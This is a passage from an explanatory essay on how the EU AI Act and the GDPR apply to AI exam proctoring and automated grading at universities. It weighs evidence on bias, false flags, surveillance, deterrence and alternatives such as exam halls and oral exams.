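- **Explanation:** under Article 86, if a decision based on the system's output seriously affects her, she can ask the university what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.
- **Complaint:** under Article 85, she can complain to the market surveillance authority if she believes that someone has broken the Act.
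- **Data protection:** under the GDPR, she can request her data, contest a fully automated decision and seek compensation for unlawful processing.

The rights to information and explanation apply only to high-risk systems, so a student flagged by an exempted "confirmation tool" could not rely on them. The AI Act also gives her no right to have a misconduct finding overturned, so she would need to use the university's appeal procedure or go to court.

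### When the rules apply

The prohibition on emotion inference has applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Commission dates the rules on its enforcement from 2 August 2026, and member states were still designating the responsible authorities in May 2026. During the first eighteen months, a school that used emotion inference was breaking the law, but the affected student might have had no AI Act authority to complain to.

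The Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The others are meant to turn requirements such as accuracy and human oversight into something providers can test.

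Some existing software may be exempt from the duties for longer. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the rules cover products already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin. The guide uses the original date of August 2026, which the postponement should move to December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. That will probably protect students at many state universities eventually, but a private university could keep using an old, unchanged product without the high-risk safeguards.

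### The Commission's first review

The European Commission must review both lists every year. In its first report, of 20 May 2026, it proposed no change to the rules for education. The only gap it found in the prohibitions concerned AI that generates sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. The Digital Omnibus added a prohibition on such systems, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Lawmakers can therefore extend Article 5 quickly when they agree that a practice is harmful enough.

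The report considers personalised learning but not exam proctoring. It finds little evidence that systems for independent study are as dangerous as those already on the high-risk list. It also rejects, for now, calls to prohibit emotion recognition outside work and education, because it finds no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules are insufficient. Those rules had not yet begun to apply, so such evidence was very unlikely to exist.

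Support for the current lists is also weaker than it appears. Of 547 responses to the Commission's consultation, just over 10% proposed new prohibitions and about 20% proposed additions to the high-risk list. The Commission counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied. Most member states that took part saw no need for changes, but many of them said it was too early to judge.

The report also sets a demanding test for any future ban on proctoring. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way that Article 5 does not yet cover, and other EU laws must leave a gap. The second condition would be harder to meet, because the GDPR already restricts exam monitoring and courts have applied it. Campaigners would need to show that universities and regulators routinely fail to apply the GDPR properly, or that students remain unprotected even when they do.

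## The arguments for a ban and for regulation, tested against the evidence

Critics of AI exam proctoring argue that it discriminates, that it flags innocent students while missing cheats, that students can't refuse it, and that a law forbidding emotion inference in schools should also forbid proctoring. Better software could in principle resolve the first two objections, but the third would apply even if the software made no mistakes.

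### Discrimination

The argument depends on three premises: the software flags some groups of students more than others, those groups don't cheat more, and nobody will correct the difference. The first two have decent evidence, though it concerns software that universities used around 2020.

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), a University of Louisville study, examined the reports that Respondus Monitor, a common American product, gave instructors after one exam in each of four large science courses. The researchers sorted about 357 students into three groups by skin tone, using the photo each student took before the exam.

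| Skin tone | Students | Average flags per exam | Share of exam with face detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 78% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 87% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 92% |

Most of the gap came from flags for a face missing from the frame. Men and women received similar numbers of flags overall, but the software flagged women with darker skin 5.6 times as often as women with lighter skin.

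The researchers watched the recordings still available for 298 students to find out whether behaviour explained this. They found no significant difference between the groups in apparent cheating, noise or movement. Students with darker and medium skin more often had the light behind or beside them, though the difference was small. The exact ratios are uncertain because the darker group had only 41 students. The researchers didn't know whether any instructor had accused a student because of these flags.

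Examplify, the leading exam software in American law schools, used face recognition to compare students with their ID photos. For *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) extracted the model and ran it on four public photo collections. On average, it failed to match two photos of the same person 11.47% of the time. The racial gap varied by collection. In one, the model wrongly rejected 20% of comparisons for Black people and 13% for white people. In another, it wrongly rejected about 1% or less for both groups, with a slightly higher rate for white people. A vendor could therefore choose a collection on which its product looks fair, so a useful test has to use photos like those a webcam takes in a student's bedroom.

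Defenders of regulation reply that bias can be measured and corrected. They are right that it can be measured, since the Louisville researchers needed little more than reports that instructors already receive. A university could also ask for the kind of check that Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025) designed in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, which looks for effects of gender, age and nationality on human proctors' decisions.

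It is less certain that these disparities can be corrected. In *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective With Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security*, Fauss and Choi (2025) derived a detector that caps the false alarm rate in each group separately, but they illustrated it with synthetic data. Proctoring companies have suggested, more crudely, that students with darker skin put more light on their faces. That may reduce the flags, but it makes students compensate for the software's weakness.

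This evidence supports compulsory independent testing more than a ban. The case for a ban becomes stronger if universities keep buying the software based only on vendors' claims.

### The student who took VU Amsterdam to the human rights institute

Robin Pocornie, a bioinformatics student, sat exams with Proctorio at VU Amsterdam in 2020–21. The software displayed "face not found" or "room too dark" and sometimes removed her from the exam, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). She ended up taking exams with a lamp shining in her face. When she complained, the university denied any discrimination. It had asked Proctorio, which said an external investigation had found nothing wrong. The Dutch education minister Dijkgraaf (2022) told parliament that this study was confidential.

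Pocornie took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In an interim ruling in December 2022, the Institute found discrimination plausible enough that VU had to prove it had not discriminated. VU submitted a statistical analysis by one of its professors. The Racism and Technology Center, which supported Pocornie, disputed that the analysis proved this.

In its final ruling on 17 October 2023, the Institute concluded that Pocornie had not had more trouble than other students and that her problems had other causes, such as a poor internet connection and her glasses. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reported that the Institute did not blame VU for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information. But VU had waited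 seven months before dealing with her complaint, and the Institute attributed that delay to racial discrimination.

Neither side can conclude much from this judgment about the software in general. The Institute said that its judgment "does not rule out" discrimination by Proctorio or similar software in other situations, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023). In its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom criticised the Institute for judging Pocornie's case in isolation.

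The case shows that individual complaints are a poor check on bias. The university held the login data and the vendor held the bias study, and the student lost on the main point despite support from an unusually well-prepared organisation. The high-risk duty to test for bias before sale should help, although the vendor will do that testing itself.

### How often a flag is wrong

If proctoring software mostly fails to catch cheats, its intrusion achieves very little. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, tested whether it catches them at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Thirty computer science students took a test with Proctorio running. The researchers had asked six of them to cheat and five others to act nervously but work honestly.

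Proctorio flagged none of the six students who cheated. A person who independently checked the recordings caught only one, largely because the footage showed too little of what the students were doing, Motherboard reported. The software did flag honest students in noisy rooms. Proctorio's spokesman pointed to three larger studies, but those relied on surveys or statistical models and included no known cheats to detect.

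With only six cheats in the sample, even a system that catches 39% of cheats would miss all six about one time in twenty. The students also had far more technical skill than most. The experiment therefore can't show that Proctorio never catches anyone, but it makes a high detection rate among skilled students hard to believe. Burgess and colleagues likewise found that the anti-cheating measures in all four products they examined were easy to get around.

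Even much better software would produce many false flags, because most students don't cheat. In a hypothetical exam with 1,000 students, 5% cheat, and the software flags 70% of the cheaters and 5% of the honest students.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who cheat | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Honest students | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |

More than half of the flagged students are innocent, even though the software wrongly flags only 5% of honest students. If only 1% of students cheat, the software produces seven true flags and about 50 false ones per 1,000 students.

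Human review can correct much of this. Suppose reviewers clear nine in ten of the flagged honest students and confirm eight in ten of the flagged cheats. That leaves 28 cheats and about five innocent students facing a misconduct case. Reviewers would still miss the 15 cheats the software never flagged, unless they watched all the recordings.

Those review rates may be too high for gaze footage. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) warns that proctors may judge it less consistently than they judge plagiarism, for example. Software can also direct reviewers to the wrong recordings. In the Louisville study, 12 of the 298 students showed signs of possible cheating, and Respondus Monitor had given eight of those 12 its lowest priority for review.

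A university can reduce these risks by refusing to treat a flag as proof. According to the report of MIT's committee on AI in teaching (MIT, 2026), the university's disciplinary committee does not accept the output of software that claims to detect AI-written text as sufficient evidence. Such rules work only if cases reach the committee, and an instructor who quietly lowers a mark because of a flag bypasses the formal safeguards. At Louisville, official records showed proctoring output as supporting evidence in only three cases, but instructors told the researchers that they often relied on the flags first and rarely reported what they found.

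### Surveillance and consent

The surveillance argument is that proctoring seriously intrudes on a student's home and computer, that she can't freely refuse it, and that preventing cheating doesn't justify the intrusion.

Burgess and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence for the first two. Examplify installed a service that had extensive access to the computer, kept running when the exam program was closed, and logged which applications were open. Another company said in its privacy policy both that its software looked only at exam data and that it monitored what the student did. Even a student who read all this carefully would have had little choice, because refusing the bar exam means not becoming a lawyer.

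Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed 16 students at American universities who had official disability accommodations. Many worried that the software would misread them, and the worry took attention away from the questions. "When you're being watched, you can't breathe," one said. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that monitoring can change the performance an exam is supposed to measure, perhaps most for students who already find exams hard.

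Those who prefer regulation can answer that data protection law already deals with excessive monitoring, and the European rulings partly support them. The rulings differ a great deal, but much of the difference comes from how intrusive the monitoring was and whether the university had another way to hold the exam.

According to the judgment annotated by Eskens (2021), the University of Amsterdam's board approved Proctorio in May 2020 for the duration of the COVID-19 crisis, and only for exams that had no suitable alternative. The courts rejected the students' complaint. Denmark's regulator cleared plain recording during the pandemic, but it had not cleared automated monitoring before the pandemic. In Italy, even the pandemic was not accepted as a justification for an automated system.

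The argument that won in Amsterdam depended on exam halls being unavailable, so a university with usable halls can't rely on it. For most ordinary exams on campus-based courses, automated monitoring at home may already be hard to justify under the GDPR, which makes a new ban look less necessary.

But under the GDPR, each university judges whether remote monitoring is necessary, and a student who disagrees has to complain or sue after the exam. A ban in the AI Act would settle the matter in advance, though only for software that detects cheating. Plain video recording would still be judged under the GDPR. If regulators jointly stated when remote monitoring counts as necessary, they could provide much of the certainty of a ban without new legislation.

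### If emotion inference is banned, why not gaze tracking?

Lawmakers banned emotion inference because the science was weak and the people subjected to it had less power than those using it. Students are in the same position with universities during exams, and the evidence from Twente and Louisville gives reason to doubt proctoring software. It therefore seems inconsistent to ban emotion inference but allow proctoring software.

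The best reply is that cheating leaves external evidence, which the student can dispute. A recording may show a note or a second person, and a log may show that she opened another program, but nobody can check from a recording whether she was anxious. Universities also have a good reason to detect cheating, and it is hard to think of an equally good reason to measure anxiety during an exam.

This reply works well for identity checks, logs and software that detects a second person. It is much weaker for software that analyses gaze, head movements or typing rhythm, because that software infers a hidden fact from an outward sign that has many innocent causes. Lawmakers had a very similar objection to emotion inference. Pointing to human review of the results doesn't help much, because the ban on emotion inference has no exception for it.

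Consistency therefore supports a ban on inferring cheating from gaze, facial movements or typing rhythm, rather than on all exam proctoring. Kolaja's proposal drew the line by age instead. The main argument against banning these inferences is that a gaze flag can lead a reviewer to real evidence, such as a phone at the edge of the picture. Vendors could test whether this happens often enough to justify the false flags, and the burden should be on them to do so.

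### What speaks for allowing it

A university could value proctoring even if it rarely catches anyone, because it might discourage cheating. Alessio, Malay and colleagues compared 147 students in several sections of the same online course, nearly half of whom took tests without proctoring. The proctored students scored 17 points lower on average, so proctoring appears to have prevented a lot of cheating.

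Stress could account for part of such a gap, although Burgess and colleagues cite an experiment with 582 people in which remote test takers reported more stress than those tested in person and scored about the same. In a meta-analysis they also cite, proctored and unproctored scores differed by only 0.2 standard deviations, so the 17-point gap is probably not typical.

*Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* found no convincing evidence that proctored online exams in a Dutch economics programme led to more cheating than exams in a hall. The result is encouraging for remote exams, but the study relies on patterns in grades and can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the camera.

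Deterrence depends on what students believe. Kwapisz and colleagues note that research hasn't settled whether proctoring systems offer more than a placebo effect. If students behave because they think someone may be watching, a live proctor or a simple recording might deter them just as well, without gaze analysis. So although deterrence is a reason to supervise remote exams, it is so far a poor reason to automate the supervision.

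Access is a better argument against a ban. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologised to Pocornie and promised to reconsider remote testing, but said that students who can't come to campus were an important consideration. A ban without a substitute could leave students who are seriously ill or live hundreds of kilometres away with no way to take an exam.

The same software can also exclude disabled students. Kwapisz and colleagues describe how stimming (repetitive movements that some autistic people use to calm themselves) can raise false suspicions of cheating, and they cite a press report that proctoring software ejected a student for enlarging the text. Access is therefore a reason to offer remote proctoring to students who want it, alongside a real alternative.

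Chatbots can now do almost any written undergraduate assignment at MIT, so critics of proctoring can no longer simply suggest take-home work instead, as they could in 2020. Universities are already tightening supervision. TNW reports that Chicago's law school has banned phones and laptops in first-year classes and that Princeton has dropped an honour code more than a century old.

### Exam halls and redesigned assessment

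MIT's committee prefers exams with human invigilators in most cases for now, and did not conclude that universities need proctoring software. Some instructors had asked for browsers that lock the computer during an exam. The committee recommended studying these browsers, but called the current ones "buggy, error-prone" and said that using them feels like surveillance.

An exam hall solves most of the privacy problem, because the student's home stays out of view, and it makes access to a chatbot much harder. But MIT would need more rooms, and the committee worries that more weight on timed exams will discourage the long, difficult assignments from which students learn most. Timed exams also can't test whether a student can work on a hard problem for weeks.

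The committee therefore suggests oral exams, portfolios built over a semester, and written assignments followed by a conversation about them. Instructors can also ask for a document's version history, which shows whether an essay was written over several days or appeared in minutes. These methods need teaching staff and possibly smaller classes. In oral exams, examiners can also be biased and nervous students can do badly.

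MIT is a wealthy residential university, so its preferences don't transfer easily to a distance-learning university with students in twenty countries. Such a university could use local test centres with human invigilators, as some online courses did before automated proctoring spread. Students who can't reach a centre could have a live proctor on video. This is still surveillance, but it doesn't require an algorithm to judge their eye movements.

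The European Students' Union takes a similar position. Its *Statement on AI and Digitalisation* (19 June 2026) calls for "strict limitations" on AI proctoring and biometric monitoring. Universities should use them only where they are "demonstrably necessary, proportionate and subject to meaningful human oversight". This is stricter than the AI Act, which doesn't require a university to show that it has no milder alternative before using a high-risk system. The union also wants an explicit prohibition on practices that undermine students' dignity or privacy. That could cover a good part of the proctoring market, depending on how lawmakers defined those terms.

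### Grading

ESU takes a harder line on grading than on proctoring, since it wants to prohibit AI that replaces academic judgement in assessment. Concerns about accuracy alone don't justify this ban. *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that language models could already score spoken English answers as accurately as human raters, but that researchers had paid less attention to whether such models worsen bias, for instance against speakers of particular first languages.

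The usual argument for automated grading is that it is consistent, but consistency can also make bias more widespread. A model that marks down a certain dialect harms every student who writes in it, whereas a human marker with the same bias harms only the students they grade. The model's bias is easier to find, though, because a university can submit the same essay twice with only the dialect changed and compare the scores, a test it can't run on a lecturer during ordinary marking.

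A second marker can correct a bad score, but this check is much weaker if the marker sees the machine's score first. Bulut and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, among the main problems of AI in assessment. A university could have teachers mark a random sample of essays without seeing the machine's scores, compare the results by student group, and give anyone who appeals a new marker. These steps take up some of the time the software was meant to save, but they make regulation a realistic way to deal with most grading errors.

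Students at MIT also reacted badly when they had put time into an assignment and only a machine responded, an objection that better scores won't remove. The committee thought the reaction was justified and suggests giving students the AI grader with the assignment, so they can use it for feedback before a person decides the grade.

ESU's ban protects the same expectation that an academic will read the work. It would probably still allow software to suggest a mark, so lawmakers would have to define what counts as replacing a teacher's judgement. Requiring a teacher's signature would not be enough, because a teacher can approve suggested marks without reading the essays.
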